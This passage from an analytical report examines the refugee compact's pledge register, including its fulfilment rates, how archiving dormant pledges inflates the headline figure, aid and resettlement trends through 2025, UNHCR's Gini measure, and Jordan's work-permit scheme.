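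Those who made the pledges filed 2,588 progress updates between December 2023 and December 2025. Even if each update covered a different pledge, about 850 pledges, a quarter of the register, had no update in those two years. Some of these were probably complete already, so the figure does not show how many pledges lapsed. A government that stops reporting faces no penalty, and its pledge stays in the register.

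UNHCR publishes its indicator report every two years, most recently in November 2025. The indicators do not track individual pledges, so a state could break its pledges while the global figures improved.

Officials meet halfway between forums to review progress, as they did in December 2021 and in Geneva from 15 to 17 December 2025. Switzerland and UNHCR co-hosted the 2025 review, and Colombia, France, Japan, Jordan and Uganda helped to convene it. UNHCR counted 1,486 participants, of whom 260 had been displaced or stateless, the highest share at any meeting on the compact. Seven government delegations included refugee advisers and shared speaking time with them. UNHCR and the displaced and stateless participants evaluated the event together and found a persistent gap between taking part and having influence.

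Participants announced about 30 new pledges at the review, worth a total of $1.37 billion. Ireland's promise of €1 billion over four years to fight global hunger made up more than four-fifths of that sum. The money may well reach many refugees, but counting it among the pledges shows how broadly a government can define its contribution.

The 2025 review ended with recommendations that UNHCR drew from the discussion. Governments did not negotiate them, so no government could block them or force a vote like the one on the migration declaration, but none has formally agreed to follow them.

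The refugee compact also provides for support platforms, groups of governments and organisations that raise political attention and money for a particular refugee situation. The core group of the platform for Afghan refugees met during the 2025 review. Participants said the platforms help keep governments' attention on a situation and align emergency aid and development work with the host country's priorities. They also found that the platforms' value varies by place. A platform loses momentum when political interest does not lead to work on the ground, and it cannot last without the host government's commitment.

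### What participants said was wrong with the pledges

Participants in the 2025 review said that pledges needed clearer scope and timelines, and more resources, and that the forum would lose credibility without these. A government can hardly break a promise to "improve refugees' access to work" if it gives no date or number. Donors can't easily help it keep the promise either, because they can't tell what the work would cost.

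This matters for what UNHCR calls matching, which pairs one party's pledge with money or expertise from another. For example, a host government might promise to admit refugees to its public schools, and a donor might agree to pay for the extra teachers. At the review, Syria made its first pledge under the compact, which was to rebuild infrastructure and services so that refugees could return voluntarily and safely. Germany matched that pledge. Such matches seem to be too rare. In March 2026, UNHCR told its member governments that matching "remains inconsistent" (*Oral update on the Global Refugee Forum Progress Review*, 2026). Participants wanted a simpler system in which each match takes less time and money to arrange. They also noted that budget cycles, national priorities and institutions' mandates make it harder to draw up pledges.

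Host countries are hurt most when matching fails. They often pledge to change a law or open a public service, and UNHCR found that many of these reforms had slowed for lack of money and technical help. A host country that misses its target may therefore have been willing to act but short of funds, and readers cannot tell this from the register alone.

For the 2027 forum, the review recommended minimum standards for pledges, including defined beneficiaries, dated milestones and measurable outcomes. The register had grown without these standards through two forums and more than 3,000 pledges. The review also recommended a shorter submission form and public recognition for those who deliver, but no penalties.

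Another recommendation is to archive dormant pledges so that the register shows only active ones. This would make the register easier to use, but it could also inflate the fulfilment rate. UNHCR counts 20 per cent of pledges as fulfilled, and that share would rise if the total excluded dormant pledges, even if nobody did anything more for refugees. UNHCR could avoid this by keeping archived pledges public and including them in the total.

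### Whether repeated meetings build trust and learning

The forums may be useful even though they enforce nothing. Officials who meet every two years or so get to know one another and how other countries' policies work. IOM stresses that countries in the migration process share practices and learn from their peers, and reports that some countries that did not vote for the compact now take part in its follow-up. The Network also added five working groups after the 2022 declaration, so the review changed what UN agencies worked on.

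At a side event on health at the 2026 forum, for example, Thailand described how it covers registered migrant workers through social protection schemes and offers voluntary health insurance to others. The Spanish city of Fuenlabrada presented a "single-door" service through which migrants reach health care, housing and social services. WHO published its account of the event on the last day of the forum, when it was too early to know whether another country would copy either idea. A fairer test would be to look for policies that officials heard about in 2022 and their governments had adopted by 2026.

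The evidence on trust is mixed. Several European governments that had let the 2022 declaration pass without a vote opposed the next one, and the two cycles of meetings in between had not brought them closer to its supporters. Domestic anger over migration may explain this better than events at the UN. The forums may also have kept some doubtful governments involved, which would be consistent with Lithuania's decision to abstain while renewing its commitment to the objectives.

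Participants in the 2025 refugee review asked for more peer learning and more openness about problems, which suggests that earlier meetings had offered too little of both. UNHCR had tried to make the format less formal that year with "strategic dialogues" and closed workshops. Officials are more likely to admit a failure in a small private meeting than in a three-minute speech to the General Assembly. But campaigners and journalists cannot hold a government to what it admits in private, so the meetings that are best for learning may be of little use for accountability.

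## Which pledges were kept, and which were new

According to UNHCR's stocktaking report, by November 2025 the governments and organisations that made the register's 3,440 refugee pledges had marked 20 per cent of them as fulfilled, 43 per cent as in progress and 3 per cent as at the planning stage. They had sent no update on the remaining 34 per cent.

### Two fulfilment rates from one register

About 690 pledges are reported as fulfilled, which is 20 per cent of the register but 30 per cent of the roughly 2,270 pledges with a reported status. The true rate could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if every pledge without an update lapsed, to 54 per cent, if all of them were kept. The 30 per cent rate assumes that these pledges were fulfilled as often as the others. That seems optimistic, since governments and organisations have more reason to report a success than a failure, so the true rate is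 probably between 20 and 30 per cent.

Even that range assumes the reports are accurate. UNHCR (2020) began tracking pledges with a short online questionnaire that let governments answer "in the planning stage", "in progress" or "fulfilled". None of these answers fit a government that had abandoned its pledge, which may explain some of the missing responses.

The reports also tend to describe activities rather than results. The International Rescue Committee's *From Pledges to Progress, Have We Delivered?* reviews a joint pledge by Nairobi and Kampala to include refugees in city life. It lists a new integration strategy in Nairobi and computers for a youth centre, where more than 80 young people have learned digital skills. These are real steps, but the review gives no figures for how many refugees used city services before and after the pledge.

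The overall rate is also a poor guide to what states did. At the 2023 forum, states made only about 600 of some 1,750 pledges, according to UNHCR's *Outcomes of the Global Refugee Forum 2023* (2024). Charities, companies, universities and other groups made the rest, so the overall rate could be respectable even if the rate for governments was poor. *Pledging and the Global Compact on Refugees* (Ali, 2022) found that states had reported 95 of their 814 pledges, or 12 per cent, as implemented.

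Some unfulfilled pledges are not due yet. A government that promised in 2023 to do something by 2027 had not broken that promise in 2025. The fairest fulfilment rate would count only pledges whose deadline has passed, but many pledges have no deadline.

### How the choice of denominator moves the headline

The same two rates can be worked out for earlier dates:

| | Pledges in the register | Fulfilled | Share of all pledges | Share of pledges with a reported status |
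|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | about 1,400 | 22 | under 2 per cent | 7 per cent |
| December 2021 | 1,626 | 163 | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| November 2025 | 3,440 | about 690 | 20 per cent | 30 per cent |

The number of fulfilled pledges has grown substantially, and both rates have risen. But at almost every reporting date, UNHCR has changed the base of its headline figure or what it counts as success.

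In August 2020, UNHCR's *Successes, challenges and progress* described an "encouraging picture" based on about 300 updates, although more than 1,000 pledges had no update. In December 2021, UNHCR's *Where We Stand* gave a "rate of completion" of 45 per cent for all pledges. Ali's figures for that month show 163 pledges fulfilled and 611 in progress. Together these make up 48 per cent of the register, so UNHCR's completion rate probably included pledges that were still in progress.

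Shortly before the 2023 forum, UNHCR announced that one-third of the pledges with reported progress had been fulfilled. As InterAction's *Introducing the Global Refugee Forum Blog Series* pointed out, the underlying report did not give the number of pledges with updates. Without that number, readers could not work out what share of all pledges had been fulfilled.

In the November 2025 data, 95 per cent of pledges with a reported status were either fulfilled or in progress. This is the most favourable way to count, because it treats pledges in progress as successes and leaves out those with no reported status. The figure is accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that governments had kept nearly all their promises.

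The delivery rate also depends on which pledge serves as the baseline. UNHCR reports that lawyers and charities working with PILnet, a network for free legal help, provided more than 390,000 hours of assistance, almost 50 per cent more than they had pledged. But UNHCR's account of the 2023 forum lists pledges of one million hours, and the hours provided are about 39 per cent of that. The smaller pledge may be one part of the larger, or the part due by 2025.

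Early in 2026, UNHCR archived more than 750 pledges. It archives a pledge when nobody has updated it for at least two years, according to its *Pledge archiving* (2026). An archived pledge disappears from the public dashboard but can return if its maker files an update. In June, UNHCR's *A brief history of the Global Compact on Refugees in four graphs* (2026) reported that "more than one in four active pledges" were fulfilled, and noted that this excluded the archived ones.

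Removing the 750 archived pledges from the total of 3,440 leaves 2,690, and the roughly 690 pledges already fulfilled in November are 26 per cent of the remainder. Archiving alone could therefore explain why the share of pledges fulfilled rose from one in five to more than one in four. Some participants may well have fulfilled pledges in those months too, but the higher rate is not evidence that they did.

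UNHCR defends archiving by arguing that silence can have many causes. An organisation may have restructured, a host country may have lost its donor, or a government may have replaced its pledge with a more ambitious one. UNHCR does not think it should "cast aspersions". This is fair to a host country whose donor withdrew. But the refugee compact was meant to prevent reforms from failing for lack of outside money, so anyone judging the compact needs to count those that did.

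### Where the older pledges went

Some pledges had disappeared from the register before 2026. Ali counted 1,636 in May 2022, but the November 2025 total includes only 1,248 from 2019 to 2022 (639 from 2019, 381 from 2020, 174 from 2021 and 54 from 2022). At least 388 of the pledges Ali counted were therefore missing by November 2025.

The most likely explanation is an older archiving rule. UNHCR states on its page *Pledges & Contributions* that it removes any pledge not updated after four years, rather than two. This fits a chart in UNHCR's stocktaking report, which appears to show updates for 637 of the 639 remaining pledges from 2019, but for only 978 of the 1,726 from 2023. In December 2021, about half of all pledges had no known status. If UNHCR had removed the 2019 pledges without updates, reporting on the rest would look almost complete by 2025. This is an inference from the numbers,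 and some pledges may instead have been removed when their makers merged or replaced them.

If the 388 pledges were still in the register and none had been fulfilled, the total would be about 3,830 and the fulfilment rate would be slightly lower, at 18 per cent instead of 20. But UNHCR presents "some 3,400" as the number of individual pledges since 2019, and readers would not guess from this that hundreds of earlier ones are missing.

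UNHCR offers the database as a spreadsheet. Saving a dated copy is useful for an audit, because comparing it with a later one is the simplest way to find out which pledges have disappeared and who made them.

### Whether the pledges relieved another state

A government can keep its pledge without taking on any of another country's burden. In *Are the UN Member States Committed to the Global Refugee Compact's International Solidarity Norm?* (2022), Kristoffersen and Sicakkan hand-coded 754 pledges that states had made by the end of 2020 to see which involved sharing responsibility. A pledge counted only if it directly eased the pressure on at least one other state hosting refugees. Pledges to give money or technical help, or to admit refugees from a host country, could qualify, but promises to reform a state's own laws or meet its existing duties to refugees on its own territory could not.

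Norway's pledge of 50 million kroner (about $5.4 million) for a transit centre in Rwanda passed the test. The centre takes in refugees and migrants evacuated from Libya, so the money helped other states to protect them. Angola's pledge to support the local integration of refugees who chose to stay there failed, because those refugees were already Angola's responsibility. Angola's pledge does not move cost from one state to another, though it may do as much for refugees as Norway's.

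Only 105 of the 754 pledges (14 per cent) passed. They came from 32 states, mostly in Europe, and Germany, Norway, Canada and Denmark made at least seven each. None came from an African state, though many African states already host large numbers of refugees. Of the pledges that passed, 59 involved money, 28 involved resettlement or other routes to a third country, and some involved both.

The 14 per cent figure also depends on which pledges are included in the total. UNHCR had added pledges to the register from a separate meeting in October 2019 on statelessness, the condition of having no nationality. Kristoffersen and Sicakkan found 262 pledges with statelessness as a goal, none of which counted as responsibility-sharing. Without them, the share rises to 21 per cent. That is a fairer measure of what states offered under the refugee compact, but it is still low for an agreement whose main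 purpose was to spread responsibility.

UNHCR also counts better access to work and schools in host countries as progress. These reforms serve the compact's aim of self-reliance. But Kristoffersen and Sicakkan object that the 1951 Refugee Convention already requires host states to provide much of this access, and that counting it together with help from abroad hides how little other states contribute.

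A pledge could pass the study's test without being new. One German pledge that passed was to "continue to fund" fellowships for scholars at risk. A South Korean pledge that passed described a resettlement programme dating from 2015 and gave no number of future places. The study counts every pledge once, whether it is worth thousands of dollars or billions, so it measures how often states offered to share responsibility, not how much they offered.

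### Whether the money was new

InterAction's analysis of 815 pledges from the first forum, *Toward Equitable and Predictable Responsibility Sharing* (Yoon and Smith, 2021), comes closer to measuring amounts. It covers 786 pledges by states and 29 by international organisations such as the European Union, selected from a copy of the register downloaded in October 2020. Governments had labelled their own pledges inconsistently as financial, material, policy and so on, so Yoon and Smith defined the types and relabelled the pledges. Kristoffersen and Sicakkan had also found that many of the labels fit poorly. An auditor who filters the register by the original labels will therefore get unreliable totals.

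The analysis found 161 pledges of money or materials, from 65 states, worth about $6.5 billion. Germany promised $2.1 billion, the European Union $2 billion and the Netherlands $723 million, together about three-quarters of the total. If any one of the three had not pledged, the first forum would have looked much less successful.

The $6.5 billion figure is rough. Yoon and Smith call it "likely inflated" because several states included their whole humanitarian budgets without separating the part for refugees. On the other hand, 48 per cent of the pledges of money or materials had no amount that could be added to a total. Many also had no time period, so it is unclear over how many years the money was due.

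They could not test systematically whether the pledges were new, but most appeared to continue earlier commitments. Canada, for example, promised to maintain its existing $12.6 million a year in flexible funding for UNHCR for four years, a total of $50.4 million. This gave UNHCR some certainty about future income, which helps an agency plan, but it did not raise the annual amount, so an audit should not count the $50.4 million as additional money. Soon after the forum, InterAction's *Reflections on the First-Ever Global Refugee Forum* raised the same doubt about more than $3 billion in state commitments presented as new.

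Yoon and Smith also examined 299 pledges that concerned eleven major refugee situations. Host countries made 70 per cent of these, countries of origin 17 per cent and donors 13 per cent. Ali gives the 70 per cent as a share of all pledges at the forum, but it applies only to these 299. These figures probably understate what donors did, because they leave out pledges made through UNHCR or IOM, or for several regions at once, and donors often gave in these ways. Still, host countries mostly offered to change their own policies, and a handful of donors provided the money for carrying out such changes.

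Host countries' pledges varied widely in how specific they were. Tanzania promised to "continue to work with UNHCR and other stakeholders" on refugees' education, which it could fulfil with a single meeting. Somalia promised to create 250,000 jobs within five years, a quarter of them for returning refugees and people displaced inside the country, and could easily miss that target. A fulfilment rate that counts both pledges equally therefore favours countries that make vague pledges.

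Donors could be vague too. Only 11 of the 31 resettlement pledges contained a number. These came from seven states or groups of states and totalled 60,860 places, more than four-fifths of them from the European Union and Canada. The EU pledged 30,000 places for 2020, which looked like a real increase, since European countries had resettled about 41,300 refugees in the previous two years combined. According to Ali, the EU and the United Kingdom resettled fewer than 10,000 people in 2020, largely because of the pandemic. The pledge was far from met, but closed borders make it hard to tell whether governments would have kept it in a normal year.

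### What the $2.6 billion leaves out

Participants at the 2023 forum promised about $2.2 billion in direct financial contributions, according to UNHCR's initial tally. Two years later, UNHCR reported that at least 41 governments and other donors had paid out at least $2.6 billion. The later figure covers all financial pledges made at the forum or afterwards, while the tally was a first estimate of only the core pledges made at the forum, so the two figures do not show that donors paid more than they had promised.

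UNHCR counted only the original donors, to avoid counting money again when a UN agency or charity passed it on. It left out loans and any contributions for which it could not tell what share benefited refugees. The figure also doesn't include payments on pledges from 2019 or anything that donors did not report. The total paid under pledges is therefore probably higher than $2.6 billion.

The figure is much less useful for judging the compact's effect. UNHCR did not subtract what donors would have paid anyway, and a government can pledge a grant it had already budgeted. It can also pay its pledge in full while cutting other aid to refugees by a larger amount. UNHCR reports that overall funding for refugees in poorer countries fell in 2024, while donors were paying out the $2.6 billion.

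### Joint pledges and the charge of regression

UNHCR puts much of its hope in multi-stakeholder, or joint, pledges. According to Ali, only 17 per cent of pledges were joint in December 2021. At the 2023 forum, about 1,300 of the 1,750 pledges were contributions to joint ones.

When a host government, donors and charities plan a reform together from the start through a joint pledge, the reform does not have to wait for matching support. UNHCR describes joint pledges as among the most effective ways to change policy, especially when they are tied to national systems and have clear leadership. Sixty cities and regions made pledges as part of one joint pledge for local governments and their supporters, and UNHCR counts $80 million in matching funds from this and similar schemes.

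UNHCR's own figures on fulfilment are less impressive. By May 2026, participants had fulfilled only 6 per cent of the 718 commitments on self-reliance under joint pledges. The best result was 13.5 per cent, for work on particular refugee situations such as those of the Rohingya and Afghans. The rate for all active pledges was more than one in four, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because joint pledges in this form began only in 2023, while the full register includes older pledges. A better test would compare joint pledges with separate ones from the same forum on the same subjects. Until someone does that, the case for joint pledges rests mainly on examples chosen by the people who run them.

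Non-governmental organisations at the December 2025 review gave a much more negative account. Their collective statement, ICVA's *Global Refugee Forum Progress Review 2025* (2025), described a "stark regression" from the ambition of 2019 and 2023. They pointed to restrictive policies, anti-refugee rhetoric and funding cuts, and said that the EU had reduced its resettlement pledges by 75 per cent between 2024–25 and 2026–27. They also said that more than 800 refugees working as teachers, health staff and protection monitors in Kenya had lost their positions. The organisations depend on the same donors and have an interest in pressing for more money, but these are specific claims that others can check.

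UNHCR and the charities can both be right, because they are measuring different things. The register records promises and progress on them, so it omits a budget cut or a new restriction unless someone had pledged the opposite. The United States, then the world's largest aid donor, made no pledge at the 2019 forum, as Yoon and Smith note. None of its later cuts could therefore break a pledge made there. An audit of pledges has to be read alongside figures for everything else that governments did for refugees.

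### Pledges under the migration compact

None of the rates above covers the migration compact, whose pledges are on the UN Network on Migration's separate dashboard. The clearest count, 181 pledges by local governments since 2022, does not show how many were kept. To calculate that rate, an auditor would need the date, deadline and latest status of each pledge, including any that the Network had removed. To tell whether a pledge was new, the auditor would also have to compare it with what the city or state was already doing.

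Because the compacts overlap, anyone adding up pledges across the registers would also have to find and remove duplicates first. Ireland used the refugee register in 2019 to promise to raise its core funding for IOM to €1 million, explaining that IOM plays a central role in carrying out the migration compact. Cities may also present the same work under both compacts. The International Rescue Committee describes a report that covers city pledges under both, launched after an event at the 2025 refugee review.

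## Money and resettlement places for refugees

Total aid and resettlement figures show better than pledges do whether the refugee compact brought more money to poorer host countries and more places abroad for the refugees living there. Aid and resettlement are both expensive for the states that provide them, so if Downs and colleagues are right, governments will provide little more of either than they already intended.

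### Aid to poorer host countries

Official development assistance is government aid to poorer countries, as defined by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states. According to UNHCR's 2025 indicator report, donors gave $14.1 billion of it for refugee situations in low- and middle-income countries in 2020 and $14.4 billion in 2023, both in 2023 prices. The money supports refugees, their host communities and refugees who have returned home. It fell in 2021 and then recovered, rising 2.2 per cent overall. Total development assistance rose by 19.5 per cent over the same three years, from $241.8 billion to $288.9 billion.

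Refugee aid fell from 5.8 to 5.0 per cent of all aid. If its share had held steady, it would have reached about $16.8 billion in 2023, $2.4 billion more than donors gave.

This comparison makes donors look worse than they were, because they spent part of the increase in total aid at home. OECD rules let a government count as aid what it spends on refugees and asylum seekers during their first 12 months in its country. These costs rose from $9.7 billion in 2020 to $33.3 billion in 2023, mainly because of people fleeing Ukraine. OECD's *The elephant in the room* (2023) reports that they rose from 4.6 per cent of members' aid in 2021 to 14.4 per cent in 2022. Donors also sent Ukraine about $16.1 billion in 2022, according to DevelopmentAid's *Top aid donor countries in 2022*.

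Taking these items out of the total changes the result considerably:

| Refugee aid compared with | Growth of that total, 2020–23 | Refugee aid in 2023 had it kept pace | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All aid | 19.5 per cent | $16.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| All aid except refugee costs at home | about 10 per cent | $15.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| The same, also without aid to Ukraine | about 3 per cent | $14.5 billion | $0.1 billion |

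The last row is rough, since it uses the 2022 Ukraine figure for 2023 and subtracts nothing for 2020. Still, it suggests that aid for refugees in poorer countries grew about as slowly as most other aid. Donors did not clearly neglect these refugees in favour of other causes in poor countries, but they also did not give them the larger share one would hope to see if the compact had raised refugees' priority.

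The series also starts too late to compare the years before and after the vote. Donors agreed on a common method for labelling refugee aid only in October 2022, and the resulting figures start in 2020. If aid jumped in 2019 because of the compact, this series would not show it. Some of the small rise since 2020 may also reflect better reporting. UNHCR notes that reporting has improved, and the number of donors that reported aid for refugees and host communities grew from 45 to 53.

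That number is one of the compact's official indicators, but it is a poor guide to how much money was given. The 50 smallest donors together gave less than 3 per cent of the total for 2020 to 2023. The United States gave 32 per cent, and adding the EU institutions and the World Bank, which ties some of its finance to reform, brings the share to more than half. Funding therefore still depended on very few donors, although the compact was meant to spread responsibility.

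Funding for refugees does not closely match the number a country hosts. In 2023 Iran hosted 3.8 million refugees but was not among the ten largest recipients of funding, while Jordan and Lebanon received close to $1 billion each. Donors' relations with a host government probably matter as much as the number of refugees it hosts.

UNHCR and the World Bank estimate that supporting refugees in low- and middle-income countries would cost $22 billion a year for basic needs, $11 billion for health care and $9.3 billion for schooling. Aid in 2023 came to about a third of the total. Host governments and refugees pay for part of the rest, and many needs go unmet.

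### The cuts since 2024

The OECD estimated that total development assistance fell by about 9 per cent in 2024 and projected a further fall of 9 to 17 per cent in 2025. UNHCR calculates that if refugee aid followed the same path, it fell to $13.1 billion in 2024 and to between $10.9 billion and $11.9 billion in 2025, which would be 16 to 23 per cent less than in 2020. The projected cuts come largely from France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, which together provided 40 per cent of refugee aid in 2023. The OECD called the outlook beyond 2025 highly uncertain.

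UNHCR's *Global Report 2025* (2026) shows that its available funds fell 24 per cent, from $5.2 billion in 2024 to $3.9 billion in 2025. Its budget stayed close to $10.6 billion, so the unfunded share rose from 52 to 63 per cent.

The gap between UNHCR's budget and the cash it receives is a less reliable measure than the cash itself, because UNHCR sets the budget from its own assessment of needs. The budget also includes stateless people and people displaced inside their own countries, whom the refugee compact mostly does not cover. But the fall in cash is severe. UNHCR last had this little money in 2016, when it was responsible for fewer than half as many people. By January 2026 it had cut 6,600 positions, a third of its workforce, and had a presence in 122 countries and territories, down from 137.

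The remaining money also came with more conditions. Donors tightly earmarked $1.55 billion in 2025, up from $1.15 billion, so UNHCR could spend it only on the purposes they had chosen. All other funding fell by roughly 40 per cent, from about $4.0 billion to $2.4 billion. In the refugee compact, states had called for flexible funding over several years where possible. UNHCR now has much less money that it can move to crises donors have overlooked.

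UNHCR's funds fell faster in 2025 than the OECD expected total aid to fall. If the compact protected refugee aid, we would expect that aid to fall by less than aid in general. The comparison is only suggestive, since UNHCR receives just part of the money for refugees and has long relied heavily on the United States. But it gives no sign that governments spared refugees from cuts because of their commitments under the compact.

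### How many refugees other states took in

UNHCR publishes two counts of resettlement that are easy to confuse. The narrower count covers refugees who leave a host country with UNHCR's help. The wider count uses government arrival figures and includes other channels, mainly sponsorship, in which private groups support refugees after they arrive. In 2025 the wider count was more than twice the narrower one.

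UNHCR's resettlement statistics give these narrower figures, rounded to the nearest thousand:

| Year | Departures with UNHCR's help |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 126,000 |
| 2017 | 65,000 |
| 2018 | 56,000 |
| 2019 | 64,000 |
| 2020 | 23,000 |
| 2021 | 39,000 |
| 2022 | 58,000 |
| 2023 | 96,000 |
| 2024 | 117,000 |
| 2025 | 37,000 |

UNHCR's indicator report describes 2024 as a "record high" for resettlement departures in one place and as the highest year since 2016 in another. Only the second description is right, because departures were about 8 per cent higher in 2016. The report also presents as a success that 2024 departures reached 106 per cent of the annual target. They reached the same percentage in 2019 with little more than half as many refugees, because the target was much lower then.

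A record in 2024 is more plausible on the wider count, but still uncertain. UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) describes the 188,800 arrivals that year as the most for at least four decades, but UNHCR's report for 2016 put arrivals in 2016 at 189,300. UNHCR may have revised the older figure since, but the two years were probably about level.

Whether the compact appears to have helped resettlement depends heavily on the baseline. From 2019 to 2025, an average of 62,000 refugees a year left for resettlement with UNHCR's help, compared with about 60,000 in 2017 and 2018 and 82,000 from 2016 to 2018. Leaving out 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic closed borders, raises the later average to 74,000, still between the two baselines. None of these comparisons shows a lasting increase.

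UNHCR's *Resettlement and complementary pathways* reports that resettlement departures fell by 68 per cent in 2025, from 116,528 to 37,248. Submissions, the cases that UNHCR puts forward for a government to consider, fell by 83 per cent, from 203,777 to 34,981. UNHCR calls both figures the lowest in over 20 years, although departures were lower in 2020. UNHCR had filled the quotas that governments offered, so the main shortage was of places. Its spending on resettlement and similar routes also halved, which will make it harder to prepare cases quickly if governments reopen their programmes.

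A resettlement case can take months or years, so low submissions in 2025 are likely to hold down departures in later years too. Some refugees whose cases UNHCR submitted in 2024 are presumably still waiting and could travel sooner if governments allowed it.

UNHCR estimated that 2.9 million refugees needed resettlement in 2025. Arrivals that year, even on the wider count, equalled about 3 per cent of that number. In June 2026 UNHCR (2026) put the need for 2027 lower, at 2.4 million, partly because conditions in Syria had changed. The agreed goals are far smaller. UNHCR's *Projected Global Resettlement Needs 2026* (2025) gives a goal of 120,000 refugees for 2026, and UN News (2026) reports that countries are off track for the 130,000 places planned for 2027.

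### The series without the United States

Each year the American president decides how many refugees the country may admit. Donald Trump cut the number sharply in his first term, Joe Biden raised it again, and Trump suspended the programme in January 2025. The wider count, with figures for the earlier years from UNHCR's reports at the time, shows how much these decisions matter:

| Year | All countries | United States | Canada | All others |
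|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 189,300 | 96,900 | 46,700 | 45,700 |
| 2018 | 92,400 | 22,900 | 28,100 | 41,400 |
| 2024 | 188,800 | about 105,000 | about 49,000 | about 35,000 |
| 2025 | 81,800 | 11,500 | 38,800 | 31,500 |

The country figures for 2024 are estimates based on the percentage changes in UNHCR's report for 2025. Resettlement arrivals in the United States fell by 89 per cent in 2025, which implies about 105,000 in 2024, give or take 5,000.

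Total resettlement arrivals fell by 57 per cent in 2025. Arrivals in countries other than the United States fell from about 84,000 to 70,300, or by roughly 16 per cent. The United States therefore accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the total fall. It had also accounted for about 85 per cent of the rise between 2018 and 2024, so little of that rise can be credited to the compact. The United States had voted against the compact, and its changes of president explain the timing much better than the compact does.

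The other countries together admitted 69,500 refugees in 2018, the year of the vote, and 70,300 in 2025. Their total was higher in 2024, but Canada's increase since 2018 was larger than the increase for the whole group. Canada has had private sponsorship since the 1970s, and its programme might well have grown without the compact. Excluding the United States and Canada, arrivals fell from 41,400 in 2018 to about 35,000 in 2024 and 31,500 in 2025.

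The last column matters most because the compact aimed to widen the group of countries offering places. It includes Australia, which admitted 18,800 refugees in 2025, 9 per cent more than in 2024. France admitted 3,100, Germany 2,200 and the United Kingdom 1,000. European governments could fairly say that they were sheltering millions of Ukrainians by then. But refugees elsewhere waiting for a place had fewer countries to turn to when the United States closed its programme.

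### Family, work and study routes

Besides resettlement, UNHCR and the OECD track the family, work, study and sponsorship permits that 38 countries issue to people of eight nationalities, including Afghans, Syrians and Venezuelans. UNHCR reports more than 1.7 million first-time permits between 2016 and 2023, 61 per cent of them for family reasons.

The annual number of permits reached 285,000 in 2023, about 11 per cent above the previous peak of 257,000 in 2017. Work permits more than doubled from 2016, to 54,900, and study permits rose by 73 per cent, to 48,200. Family permits were still below their 2017 level. These routes therefore grew more steadily than resettlement and depend less on one country. Germany issued the most permits over the whole period, but Canada led in each of the last three years.

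The figures measure help for refugees only loosely, because they count permits by nationality rather than refugee status. An Iranian who is not a refugee counts if she gets a visa to study in France. Sponsored refugees appear both in these figures and in the wider count of resettlement, so adding the two totals would count them twice. A researcher testing whether the compact made a difference would at least need to check whether permits for these eight nationalities grew faster than permits for everyone else.

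### What UNHCR's measure of fairness captures

UNHCR summarizes responsibility-sharing with a Gini coefficient, a number from 0 to 1 that economists usually use to measure income inequality. UNHCR ranks countries from poorest to richest by national income per person, adjusted for price differences. It then plots their cumulative share of the world's refugees against their cumulative share of what it calls global wealth, although the figures measure income.

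In 2024, countries with 27 per cent of global wealth hosted 80 per cent of refugees. The coefficient, which measures this imbalance, was 0.72. It would be 0 if every country hosted refugees in proportion to its wealth, because the curve would then be a straight diagonal line. The curve bends further from the diagonal as poorer countries host more refugees, and the coefficient is twice the area between the two.

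UNHCR reports a modest but consistent improvement since the compact, but the coefficient can improve without any help reaching poor host countries. In a world of two countries, for example, the poor one might have 20 per cent of the wealth and host 80 of the 100 refugees. With two countries, the coefficient is the difference between those two shares, 0.8 minus 0.2, or 0.6. If a war next to the rich country then drives 60 new refugees into it, each country hosts 80. The poor country's share of refugees falls to half, which lowers the coefficient to 0.3, although the poor country hosts as many refugees as before.

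High-income countries hosted 16 per cent of the world's refugees in both 2018 and 2020. Their share rose to 24 per cent in 2022 and 27 per cent in 2024, after millions of Ukrainians fled to nearby countries. The EU admitted them under a binding directive adopted in 2001, long before the compact. Hosting them is a real contribution, and by the end of 2025 Germany had 2.7 million refugees of all nationalities, more than any country except Colombia. But European states took in Ukrainians mainly because the war was close, for the same reason that Jordan and Lebanon had taken in Syrians.

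UNHCR acknowledges that Ukrainians account for much of the shift, but says a slight improvement remains when it leaves them out. The war therefore doesn't explain the whole change, but the rest may have causes other than the compact. Asylum seekers who reach a rich country on their own lower the coefficient if that country lets them stay. Economic growth in a host country can also change the coefficient, even if no refugees move.

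The formula does not include money, so the coefficient would stay the same even if donors paid the full cost of every refugee in Uganda. Resettlement is included, but arrivals in 2024 were only about half of one per cent of the world's refugees. Rich states could double both their aid and their resettlement places, and the coefficient would hardly change.

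## Refugee law and services in host countries

The best evidence for the refugee compact comes from host countries. Since the 2018 vote, Ethiopia and Kenya have passed laws that widen refugees' right to work, and Mauritania has handed the clinics in its main refugee camp to the health ministry. But the World Bank was paying for reforms in all three countries, and Ethiopia and Kenya had begun theirs before the vote. An earlier deal with Jordan shows that funding can bring about reform without a global compact.

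### The Jordan Compact of 2016

Jordan and a group of donors agreed on the Jordan Compact at a conference in London in February 2016. Despite its name, it is not part of either global compact. Jordan promised to open about 200,000 jobs to Syrian refugees through work permits. Donors offered grants and $1.9 billion in cheap loans. The European Union also relaxed its rules on which goods count as Jordanian, so that firms in certain industrial zones could export to it more easily if refugees made up at least 15 per cent of their staff.

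The World Bank provided $300 million, later $400 million, to be paid out as the government reached agreed targets. Lenner and Turner explain in *Beyond indicators* (2024) that the largest payment depended on the number of work permits, so permits became the main concern of employment programmes for refugees in Jordan.

By March 2024 Jordan had issued nearly 446,000 permits, more than twice the target of 200,000. But that total counts permits rather than people, and a permit lasts a year at most, so a worker who renewed four times is counted five times. The total also includes permits for work already done and for temporary jobs with charities, some as short as three months. The number of Syrians with a valid permit peaked at 62,195 in 2021, less than a third of the target, according to The Jordan Times' *For Syrian refugee Ahmad, end of work permit access deepens struggle* (2025). The Joint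 Data Center's *Learning from the Jordan Compact* reports that Jordan had already issued or renewed 80,000 permits by January 2018, but that only 35,000 to 40,000 were valid at any time.

Lenner and Turner cite several studies in which Syrians with a permit felt safer at work and less likely to face police harassment or deportation, though their pay and conditions hardly improved. The trade terms achieved less, since only 15 exporters used them. The World Bank (2024) takes a more favourable view, noting that the annual number of permits doubled between 2019 and 2023, to 90,000, and that Jordan lifted restrictions on refugees' home businesses in tailoring, food and crafts.

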